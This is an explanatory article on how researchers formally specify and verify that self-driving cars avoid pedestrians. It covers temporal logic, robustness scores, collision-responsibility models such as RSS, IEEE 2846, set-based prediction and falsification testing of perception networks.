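# Formally specifying that a self-driving car will not drive into pedestrians

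## What a formal specification is, and what the sentence about pedestrians leaves open

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of a system are correct. Computer scientists in the field of formal methods use these specifications to try to prove that hardware and software do what they should, whereas ordinary testing can only check a sample of cases. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, and programmers have found many bugs with them. Researchers have since tried to apply the approach to self-driving cars, where the obvious first requirement is that the car will not drive into pedestrians. This requirement is easy to understand in English but hard to state mathematically, because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, a pedestrian can walk into a car, and no car can stop in every circumstance.

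### What goes into a proof

Formal verification needs three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment (the assumptions about everything outside the system), and a property Φ that the system should have. A program called a verifier then checks whether S satisfies Φ in environment E. If it does not, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, a run of the system that shows step by step how the violation happens. If it does, some tools also provide a proof that other people can check.

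*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a position paper on proving properties of AI systems, illustrates the three inputs with an automatic emergency brake. S is the camera, the neural network that finds objects in its images, the controller that determines when to brake, and the car itself. E contains the other vehicles, pedestrians, objects on the road, and the driver. Φ is roughly the requirement that the moving car keep a safe distance from everything else on the road.

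A "yes" covers only what the engineers wrote into S and E. If no pedestrian in E ever steps out from behind a parked van, the proof does not cover a real one who does. If E lets pedestrians do anything at all, some pedestrian in it will leap under the wheels from half a metre away. The answer will then be "no" for every car anyone could build, and the engineers will learn nothing about their brakes from the counterexample. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that environment models this permissive can produce many spurious bug reports. E therefore has to include what people really do while ruling out enough other behaviour that a good car can pass, and people are the part of the environment that researchers model worst.

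### The software inside the car

S has parts of its own. In most designs the driving software is a chain, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes in the usual four steps. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with their types, positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The commands move the car, the movement changes what the sensors receive, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop. Each step receives only what the previous step passes on. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically passes on a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene. The planner therefore has only a box labelled "pedestrian" to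 work with.

Ground truth is the actual state of the world, as opposed to the perception system's output. In a simulator, it is known exactly because the program places every pedestrian. On a real street, nobody has it, and the closest substitute is a recording labelled by hand.

### A language for "always" and "eventually"

Many researchers write Φ in signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic published in 2004. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a plain introduction. An STL formula is built from comparisons on measured quantities, such as "the distance is more than one metre". Logical words (not, and, if) combine these comparisons, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. The most important operators here are "always", written G or □, and "eventually", written F or ◇. Either can carry a time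 interval, so F over [0, 2] means "at some moment within the next two seconds". "Always" suits safety requirements, where something bad must never happen, and "eventually" suits reaching a goal. Nesting the two expresses reactions, such as "always, if a person steps onto the crossing, then within two seconds the car stands still".

An STL formula also assigns each behaviour a number, called its robustness, which measures by how much the behaviour satisfies or violates the formula. The robustness of a comparison such as "distance more than 1 m" is the margin, in this case the distance minus 1 m. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

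Suppose a car approaches a person, and four successive measurements of the distance between them are 6, 3, 1.2 and 0.4 metres. The requirement is that this distance is always more than 1 metre.

| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Margin over 1 m | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The minimum of the margins is −0.6, so the robustness is −0.6 m. The car violated the requirement, and at the worst moment it was 60 centimetres too close. The three good measurements do not raise the score. Under "eventually more than 1 m", the same drive would score +5 because one good moment is enough to meet that requirement.

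The robustness value is useful because a computer can minimise it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which one car follows another and the gap between them must stay above zero from the fifth time unit on. One simulated run has a robustness of −1.0841, with the worst violation at time 5.2446. An optimiser can vary the other car's acceleration to look for the run with the lowest robustness, and any run below zero is a counterexample. Researchers call this search falsification. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists, but researchers still use falsification because, as Tuncali and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide in general whether every possible run of such a system has positive robustness.

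### The naive formula

With these tools the sentence about pedestrians takes one line:

G ( for every pedestrian j: d(car, j) > 0 )

A formal specification can require that the shortest distance between the car's outline and each pedestrian's outline is always greater than zero. Researchers write similar formulas. Rule 1 of *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, is that the outline of the ego vehicle (the car the rule applies to) never overlaps the outline of any vulnerable road user, a term for pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses a shorter formula, □¬collision, "always no collision", which leaves the difficulty of defining "collision".

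The formula has a technical flaw. Its robustness cannot fall below zero, because the distance between outlines cannot. At contact it is exactly zero, whether the car brushes a sleeve at walking pace or hits someone at 50 km/h. Zero is also the one value that the theory does not cover. The theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) is only that a positive value means satisfaction and a negative one violation. Changing "greater than zero" to "at least zero" would be worse, since every collision would then satisfy the formula. Tuncali and colleagues avoid the problem by counting any distance below a small threshold as a collision, and Chang and colleagues measure the severity of a collision separately, by kinetic energy.

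A parked car shows a more basic problem. If someone looking at a phone walks into its door, the distance drops to zero and the formula becomes false, even though the car did not drive into anybody. The formula is also satisfied by a car that never moves, as long as nobody touches it. For this reason, specifications usually pair an "always" with an "eventually". The one in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) requires that the car always stay off the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it, and that it eventually reach its target zone. Adding a destination rules out a car that stays parked, but the formula is still false when a pedestrian walks into a stationary car.

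### Who is a pedestrian?

The words "for every pedestrian" presuppose a list of pedestrians. In a simulation, the programmers make this list. On a street, somebody has to decide who belongs on it, including whether a person in a wheelchair counts and whether it matters if the wheelchair has a motor. Someone pushing a bicycle is on foot but has a bicycle's outline, and the distance d depends on whether the front wheel counts as part of the person. A definition based on walking would leave out someone lying on the road after a fall. The description of Rule 1 in *ScenicRules* explains vulnerable road users as "pedestrians, cyclists, etc.", which is clear enough for a reader but too vague for a proof.

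Even if a legislature settled all these cases, there would still be no formula leading from the pixels of a camera image to the category "pedestrian". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* calls a formal definition of each type of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the difficulty would remain with any detection method, learned or hand-written. Tools that translate English into formal logic do not help either. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with sentences that have more than one grammatical reading, whereas "the car will not drive into pedestrians" has only one sensible grammatical reading but uses nouns and verbs whose meaning is unclear.

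Φ doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian" if it forbids contact with any object, as in Tuncali and colleagues' first requirement, "The ego vehicle should not collide with an object". But hitting a drifting plastic bag then violates Φ as much as hitting a child does, and an engineer who wants the car to brake hard for the child but not for the bag still needs the category of pedestrian.

The sentence about pedestrians also leaves open which people the formula covers. If it covers everyone who is really there, only someone with the ground truth can check it. If it covers only the people perception has reported, the car can check it while driving, but a car with a detector that reports no one will always pass, because the formula is trivially true when the list of people is empty.

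### What is driving into someone?

The formula mentions only distance, so it doesn't distinguish a car driving into a pedestrian from a pedestrian walking into a car. Researchers have narrowed it in various ways. The specification in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) applies only while the car moves faster than a small threshold speed, and counts contact only with objects at least partly in the corridor in front of the car. This rightly excludes a pedestrian walking into a parked car, but it also excludes a car reversing over someone, which the specification should forbid.

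*REFINE* (2022), a method for planning safe trajectories, notes that "a parked car can be run into" and so replaces "no collision" with "not at fault". A car is not at fault if it has stopped, or if it never touches an obstacle while moving. This definition is precise but gives slightly odd results in some edge cases. A car creeping forward at walking pace is at fault when a runner hits its side, while a car that pulls across the runner's path and stops a moment before contact is not. *REFINE* mentions a stricter variant, in which the car must also stop early enough for the vehicles around it to stop safely too, but sets it aside for simplicity. Any such definition is a step towards a theory of responsibility, like the one that *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) develops for whole traffic situations.

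There is some evidence that ordinary people also consider who caused the closeness. Chang and colleagues compared their rules with human judgements of recorded driving choices. In one scene, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rules, whose clearance formula considers only distance, favoured swerving to regain it. Most of the human judges wanted the car to hold its course, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the pedestrians having caused the shortfall. This is only one scene, and it concerns clearance rather than contact.

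The formula does not include the car's speed or anything that happens after the collision. Once an "always" requirement has been violated, it stays violated, so a car that stops at the first touch and a car that drives on over the person violate it equally. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes a real case in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck first.

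### What does "will not" cover?

Read strictly, "will not" means never, under any conditions, whatever anyone does. No car can meet that requirement, and test software quickly finds violations. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if the requirement is just "do not collide with a moving object", the software's search will produce road users who steer into the car on purpose, and a powerful enough adversary will always succeed. They suggest applying the requirement only to static objects, or adding assumptions about when a car should be able to avoid a collision. Some testers do want such adversaries. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes a scenario in which a pedestrian has the role of "attacker".

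A weaker reading limits the promise to the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. These limits become part of E in the proof. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, the assumptions about the domain put bounds on how fast a pedestrian moves and require the car's own speed to be zero or more, so the car never reverses. The proof covers every combination within those bounds, however unlikely, so nobody needs to know how often each one occurs. It doesn't cover anything outside them, so a pedestrian who runs faster than the assumed maximum would be outside the promise and might not know it.

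The other way to weaken "will not" is to read it as "very probably will not". *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* does something close to this in a simulated crosswalk. Hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 8, and the car may take any action whose risk stays under a threshold. With thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 5, the car stopped before the crosswalk, nearer to it each time. With a threshold of 10 it hit the pedestrian, presumably because even a certain collision has a risk of only 8. In harder situations, such as a turn across oncoming traffic, no threshold produced reasonable driving. The English sentence also gives no unit for the probability, and one in a million per encounter is a very different promise from one in a million per year.

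### The whole car or one of its parts

Engineers also have to choose whether the specification covers the whole car or one component. The naive formula is a system-level specification, which describes what the whole car does in the world and does not mention cameras, detectors or planners. A component specification describes one part. Tuncali and colleagues give an example for sensors, which in words is: whenever an object is visible to the sensor and the sensor has not detected it, within a fixed time either the sensor detects it or the object is no longer visible.

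Neither kind of requirement implies the other. A detector can miss a person on the far pavement for several seconds without any harm, and a car with a flawless detector can still hit someone because its planner reacted late. Tuncali and colleagues therefore add a requirement that links the two levels by forbidding a collision shortly after a period of poor detection. They note that a violation would show only that the sensor fault came before the collision, and that the fault may not have caused it.

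Some papers, including *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, call a system-level specification an "end-to-end" specification, which is easy to confuse with end-to-end driving. End-to-end driving is a way of building the car in which one learned model maps sensor data to driving actions, as the neural network ALVINN did in 1989 when it turned road images into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this term "overloaded", because many recent systems described as end-to-end keep recognisable internal stages and train them together for the final driving task. A car can have an end-to-end specification whether it uses a conventional chain of modules or a single network. A car that runs on a single network may have few other specifications, since a network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no separate detector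 for a component specification to describe.

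## Motion rules that assume the pedestrian has been seen

Once a car's software has the position of every pedestrian, defining "drive into" becomes a problem in mechanics. The car needs a certain distance to stop, and a pedestrian can cover a certain distance in the same time, so the car must stay far enough away that the two distances don't overlap. Researchers have proved theorems about this, and a computer has checked some of the proofs step by step. The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the pedestrian.

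### Proofs about robots that stop in time

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves several safety properties for wheeled robots, from household machines to driverless cars. The proofs use KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the model, the robot makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. It can always brake, and it can stay still if it has stopped. It can choose a new curve and accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle passes a test. The obstacles can move in any way at speeds up to V.

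The simplest property is static safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle that stands still. Passive safety covers moving obstacles:

v ≠ 0 → distance > 0

The requirement allows contact only while the robot is at rest, so someone walking into a parked car no longer makes it false. Like the "not at fault" rule in *REFINE*, it still allows a robot to stop right in front of a runner.

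Passive friendly safety closes that gap by requiring the robot to stop with enough room left for the other party to stop too. The robot must leave an extra distance of V²/(2b_o) + τV, where τ is the longest reaction time and b_o the weakest braking assumed for the other party. If the other party has this room and does not use it, the robot still counts as safe.

For passive safety, the test that the robot must pass before accelerating is:

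distance > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration and A its maximum acceleration. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The rest covers the ε seconds before the next decision, when the robot may be accelerating, and the extra braking this acceleration would require. The proof shows that while the robot moves, its distance from the obstacle always exceeds the sum of the first two terms. Mitsch and colleagues supplied this inequality by hand, and KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

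The theorem holds for any values of these parameters, so an engineer can put in numbers and calculate how fast a robot may drive. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², runs its controller every 0.05 seconds, and has 1.25 m of clearance may drive at up to 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.77 m/s if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. If the controller is slower and obstacles can move twice as fast, the permitted speed through a narrow door is zero.

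A robot that never moves is also passively safe. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that their robot can reach waypoints and cross an intersection by a deadline. The intersection proof needs the stronger assumption that obstacles keep up a minimum speed and never turn back, but pedestrians often stop halfway or turn back.

The proofs allow the robot's measurements of its own position and speed to be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and its brakes to deliver only a fraction of the commanded force. Each error makes the required distance longer. Mitsch and colleagues leave errors in the measured distance to an obstacle for future work, and they expect these to be easier to handle than errors in the robot's own position. That is plausible when the sensors place a person at 20 m who is really at 19.5 m, but no margin for measurement error covers a person whom the sensors miss completely.

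### From "no collision" to "no collision the car caused"

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to road traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to test driving. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and that society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning code would mean starting again.

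RSS's designers promise that the car will never *cause* a collision, but not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot stop them from hitting it. They present RSS as a mathematical reading of the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

The basic formula gives the distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

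d_min = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The rear car has speed v and response time ρ. It accelerates at no more than a during the response time, then brakes at b or harder. The front car has speed v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. If the formula gives a negative value, d_min is zero. The formula covers the case where the front car brakes as hard as the model allows just as the rear car is speeding up.

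When the distance drops below d_min, the situation is "dangerous" and the rear car must make a "proper response". Its acceleration must not exceed a during the response time. It must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the situation is dangerous.

The proof that this works is by induction over time. Before any collision, the distance must first become unsafe. At that moment, by the definition of d_min, the car still has just enough room for the proper response, so it stops in time, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. RSS has matching rules for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if the sideways and lengthwise distances are both too short. The car computes its response to each road user separately and follows the strictest limit, so these limits never conflict on a shared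 road.

This was a pen-and-paper proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion and does not formalise them in logic, so their logical consequences cannot be derived. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly addresses this by formalising RSS in KeYmaera X, a newer version of the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used. It proves that there are no collisions in the direction of travel, but does not cover sideways movement.

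### A pedestrian standing ahead

For a pedestrian standing in the lane, v_f is zero, so the last term drops out. The remaining expression is algebraically the same as the static safety condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved, with ρ in place of ε.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, takes half a second to respond, and could accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It may cover 7.2 m and reach nearly 54 km/h before it starts to brake. The remaining stopping distance depends on the brakes and the road. The last two rows of the table use the passive-safety test, in which the pedestrian may also move towards the car.

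| Distance needed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² (slippery road) |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 7.2 m | 7.2 m |
| Braking to a stop | 18.5 m | 36.9 m |
| Total, pedestrian stands still | 25.7 m | 44.1 m |
| Total, pedestrian may walk at 1.5 m/s | 30.1 m | 52.3 m |
| Total, pedestrian may run at 10 km/h | 33.9 m | 59.3 m |

The two columns differ only in how hard the car can brake. If the software is set for braking at 6 m/s² but the car can brake at only 3 m/s² on that road, a car that starts to respond 25.7 m from the standing pedestrian can hit them at about 38 km/h.

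### Who has to give way

For pedestrians, RSS also has to specify where they might go and who has priority. Their route is clear at a zebra crossing but not on a residential street, so there RSS limits how fast a person can change direction and assumes that in an emergency they continue in a straight line. A person standing still might set off in any direction. If the response time is half a second and the person speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s², they could move 50 cm before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. For comparison, the RSS paper puts Usain Bolt's acceleration at 3.09 m/s². For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m, although its stated parameters give only about 5 m.

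Under RSS, priority depends on the road. Pedestrians have priority on residential streets. Cars have it on fast roads with sidewalks, where they may assume that nobody on the sidewalk will suddenly run into the road. At crossings with lights, priority changes with the signal. But RSS also includes the rule that right of way "is given, not taken". If a pedestrian steps out against a red light 30 m in front of the car in the example, on a dry road, the car has to stop and is responsible if it hits them. At 20 m, the car can no longer be sure of stopping, and RSS does not hold it responsible for the collision.

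RSS requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. However, it defines an evasive manoeuvre as one that ends with no collision, so the definitions as written don't seem to require anything of a car with priority that cannot avoid the pedestrian but could hit them more slowly. In the 20 m case, a car that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h, while a car that doesn't brake hits them at 50 km/h. Under RSS, neither car would be responsible, even though the slower impact would probably injure the pedestrian much less.

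Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they did not make the proper response. When everyone can see everyone else, any collision has at least one responsible party, so if all road users comply there are no collisions, which the paper calls "utopia". Pedestrians are road users too, so this result also requires them, including toddlers, to keep to the assumed limits on acceleration.

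### People hidden behind parked cars

A car cannot respond to someone it cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the most cautious rule, which would assume that every hidden spot contains someone moving at the worst possible speed, because a car could then never pull out of a side street next to a building. A fast enough vehicle might always be coming from behind the building.

RSS lets the car assume that hidden road users stay within certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. Anything faster is an "unreasonable situation" that the car need not plan for. Once the hidden person becomes visible, the ordinary rules apply. If a child is behind a parked car, the paper lets the car assume that the child will not run out in front of it.

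That assumes a lot about a child, but arithmetic shows why the designers needed some assumption like it. If a child runs at 3 m/s and there is one metre between the parked car and the path of the passing one, the child covers that metre in a third of a second, which is less than the half-second response time. A car that always had to be at rest before such a child reached it could not drive past at any speed. With two metres between them, it could pass at about 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. People do drive past parked cars, and they slow down more outside a school. RSS includes that judgement in the speed it assumes for a hidden child, which cannot be derived mathematically.

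Mitsch and colleagues assign responsibility differently in a fourth property, passive orientation safety. Their robot must be able to stop within the area it can see. If someone comes from outside that area and hits the robot, the collision counts as that person's fault. This requirement prevents a car from taking a bend faster than its view allows, but it does not protect a child who runs out from the side.

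The result that at least one party is responsible for every collision can also fail when a road user is hidden. If the car in front swerves round a stopped vehicle at the last moment, the car behind may hit the stopped vehicle without having broken any rule. Under RSS, it is possible that neither party is responsible for such a collision.

### What became a standard

RSS's designers wanted regulators to set its parameters because these values determine what any driver may assume about others. Each value is a compromise. For example, if the car allows for the car in front braking very hard, the model covers more real situations, but the car must keep longer gaps. At the extreme, it must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

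The engineering association IEEE took up part of this idea in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. Like RSS, the standard is based on the principle that a safety model should rest on explicit assumptions about what other people will reasonably do. It defines a minimum set of "reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios" (IEEE, 2022) that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving. The assumptions concern how other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, move (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). The standard does not make the RSS formula compulsory, and IEEE has published a paper showing how several different models use the assumptions.

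Developers still have to choose the numbers. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* gives the example of a car doing 40 mph beside a sidewalk where a pedestrian is walking. The developer has to consider what that pedestrian might do, and separately decide how fast the pedestrian might move into the road. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on that decision, including methods for finding suitable values, updating them as a scene develops, and validating the choice.

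IEEE has since amended the standard to cover additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft of the amendment, 2846a, was on sale in May 2026, and IEEE (2026) expected to issue the formal version that summer.

### Friction, slope and other things the car does not know

The worked example took the braking as given. On a real road the car has to estimate it, which is the main objection Koopman and colleagues raise in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). RSS requires a car to know something about its own state, the state of the vehicle ahead, the shape of the road and the driving conditions. All of these vary, and the car knows none of them exactly. The objection came partly from people close to RSS. Co-author Jack Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye, and he chaired the IEEE 2846 group for more than two years, according to IEEE (2022).

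On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². In the example, this adds less than 2 m to the stopping distance on the dry road but about 7 m on the slippery one. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², stopping would take about 118 m even on a level road. A car that always allowed for ice would avoid overestimating its braking, but it would be useless in summer traffic. Koopman and colleagues describe this as a conflict between safety and permissiveness, meaning how freely a system can operate without violating its safety constraints. They find that the wide range of driving conditions makes the conflict especially hard to resolve.

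Defenders of the formal approach can answer that the proofs require only bounds, not exact values. In the proof about weakened brakes by Mitsch and colleagues, for example, the required distance is 44.1 m if the brakes deliver at least half their nominal 6 m/s², the same distance as in the slippery column of the table. RSS likewise allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues themselves suggest working with a "μODD", a small part of the operational design domain. The car would use the bounds for the conditions it appears to be in, rather than one set for all conditions.

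The car can also check some assumptions while driving. Mitsch and colleagues use their proof to derive a monitor, a small program that compares each new measurement with what the model allows. If an obstacle moves faster than V, for example, the monitor can trigger an emergency stop. But the robot uses V to calculate how early it has to brake, so someone who suddenly exceeds V may already be too close by the time the monitor reacts.

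The reply keeps the theorem valid, but for the guarantee to apply on a real street, someone must also establish that the bounds hold there. Koopman and colleagues treat the remaining doubt as the probability that the car has chosen a μODD that covers its current surroundings. Engineers cannot get that probability from the equations of motion, but the equations do show exactly which quantities they have to bound. After a crash, investigators can then check whether the road was more slippery, or the pedestrian faster, than the software assumed.

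### Covering every legal movement

Set-based prediction calculates the whole area that a pedestrian could reach by each moment in the near future, rather than forecasting one probable path. The car may use only a path that stays clear of that area.

The passive-safety test already contains a crude motion rule. In the dry-road example, the car takes about three seconds to respond and stop, and in that time a person walking at up to 1.5 m/s could reach any point within 4.5 m of where they started. In a narrow street, a circle of that radius around someone on the sidewalk would often cover the whole lane, so the car would have to slow down or stop for everyone it passed.

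When Matthias Althoff and colleagues calculate where other road users could go, they shrink the area by leaving out behaviour that would make those road users solely responsible for an accident, according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018). Koschi, Pek, Beikirch and Althoff applied this approach to pedestrians in a 2018 conference paper on set-based prediction in cities "considering formalized traffic rules", which *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) cites.

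An advantage of this approach is that the car does not have to predict which legal movement a pedestrian will choose. Someone at a crossing may walk, wait or turn round, and the calculation covers all three as long as they are in the set. The weakness is in handling illegal movements. If the rules exclude jaywalking from the set, the calculation does not protect jaywalkers, and if the rules include it, the car must again allow for the large circle. RSS requires the same choice about whether a car may assume that people on the sidewalk will stay there.

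*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories* claims that a car using RSS or the set-based method can guarantee not to cause a collision "within the next one or two seconds". In the example, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes longer than that to stop, even on a dry road. A guarantee about stopping for a pedestrian would need a prediction covering at least the time the car takes to stop.

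### The list that the rules start from

RSS, the robot proofs and set-based prediction all begin with the positions of the people around the car. For the software that chooses the car's actions, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a "sensing state" that represents the world faithfully and without limitations, and they deal with sensor errors separately. They propose having at least two independent systems detect each object, so that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion. This reduction comes from multiplying two small probabilities of failure, which is valid only if the systems fail independently. A pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road in heavy rain could be hard for both systems to detect.

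The list must also include each object's type. In RSS, the type of road user determines how fast it might accelerate, which routes it might take and who has priority. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) describes a classification failure in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the perception system could not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict where she was going.

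Engineers can compensate for a limited error in a detected pedestrian's position by having the car keep a longer distance, which is the idea behind perception contracts. But the software calculates no safe distance for a pedestrian it has not detected.

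## Specifying the whole braking system instead of the detector

The motion rules start from a list of the people around the car, but nobody can define formally what makes such a list correct. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley, and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University, recommends specifying only what the whole car must do, and not what the neural network that detects objects must do. The paper uses the automatic emergency brake as its example.

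A formal specification of the detector would have to define every type of road user, whereas a specification of the car needs only distances and speeds. The requirement chosen for the brake is that the car keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This requirement doesn't mention any learned component, so engineers can retrain the detector's network, or replace it with a laser scanner, without rewriting the requirement. A mistake by the network, such as taking a van for a bus, doesn't violate the requirement if the car still stops in time.

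### How simple is the requirement?

In the October 2017 version of their paper, Seshia and colleagues wrote that this property should be "straightforward" to specify. In a later revision, they dropped that description and warned that there are "many nuances" in specifying, modelling and verifying such a system.

One difficulty is choosing the minimum distance. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) begins with an example in which the car must stay more than 5 m from an obstacle, but its main experiment requires only that the car not touch the obstacle. Five metres is reasonable behind another car, but no car could keep 5 m from every object on a street lined with parked cars. A minimum of zero would allow a car to stop a centimetre from a pedestrian. A usable minimum would have to depend on speed, as it does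 in RSS, and probably also on the type of object. In that case the specification would again have to distinguish a child from a plastic bag.

The two versions also differ on whether the detector needs a specification. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues thought a formal one might be unnecessary, and that an approximate one, inferred from the detector's behaviour, could be enough for testing it. In the later revision, engineers first specify the whole car, then work backwards to find constraints on the detector's inputs and outputs that would guarantee the car meets its specification. These constraints form a partial specification of the detector. It covers only what the brake needs, and humans don't have to be able to read it.

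The later revision also recommends specifications that are both Boolean and quantitative. Boolean specifications, which are either true or false, are easier to combine, while quantitative ones let an optimiser search for the worst case. STL provides both. The revision also mentions rulebooks, which rank several requirements by priority.

### Finding the detector errors that matter

A specification of the whole car is hard to test because the car's input now includes every picture the camera could take. The number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits. Dreossi and colleagues developed compositional falsification to avoid searching through all of them. The method first works out when the detector's answer affects whether the car meets the specification, then looks for detection errors only in those situations.

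In the test of the method, a simulated car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m behind a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance when the vehicle is within 30 m. Beyond 30 m, the braking system relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies its images. The specification is that the distance between the car and the vehicle is always greater than zero.

Dreossi and colleagues first replaced the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and simulated many combinations of starting speed and distance. The car still crashed in some of them, so no improvement to the detector could have prevented those crashes. They then repeated the simulations with an imaginary network that is always wrong. In some of these the car was still safe, because it didn't need the camera. They call the remaining combinations, where the car is safe with the perfect network but crashes with the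 always-wrong one, the region of uncertainty. They could calculate this region without generating any pictures, because they had fixed both imaginary networks' answers in advance.

They then looked for pictures within this region that a real network would get wrong. They took a picture of a desert highway, added a car, and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, rather than changing individual pixels. They spread 1,000 sample pictures evenly over these three dimensions and ran AlexNet and Inception-v3, two well-known image classifiers of the time, on them. Every picture contained a car, so they knew the right answer each time. From the results they built a simplified map of where each network fails. The map was only a rough guide, disagreeing with AlexNet on about 9% of 300 further pictures and with Inception-v3 on about 17%.

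According to the map, AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise cars in either lane. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data had too few pictures of cars in the middle.

Finally, they put misclassified pictures back into the full simulation, with AlexNet in place, to see whether the car would crash.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness | Result |
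|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No crash |

For this formula, the robustness is the smallest distance during the run. This distance can be negative, unlike the distance between outlines, because the simulation measures it along the road and apparently lets the car continue through the obstacle.

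The detection errors in the last three rows did no harm. Inception-v3's isolated mistake on a picture of a car less than 5 m away was also harmless, because the brake does not use the camera at that distance. An ordinary accuracy score would count every detection error equally, although only some cause crashes.

In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They varied the cow's position, its orientation and the amount of red in the image, found a cluster of errors, and ran simulations with the misclassified images. In most of these simulations, the car hit the cow. They did not test pedestrians in either experiment, and these networks are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current car would detect a person.

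The method finds failures but doesn't prove their absence. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that it could do so if someone verified the two simplified systems and then covered the whole region of uncertainty. However, a detector that keeps changing its answer might disrupt the rest of the software more than one that is always wrong, and inconsistent classification was part of what went wrong in the Uber crash in Tempe. A starting condition that is safe with both imaginary detectors could therefore still be dangerous with a real one.

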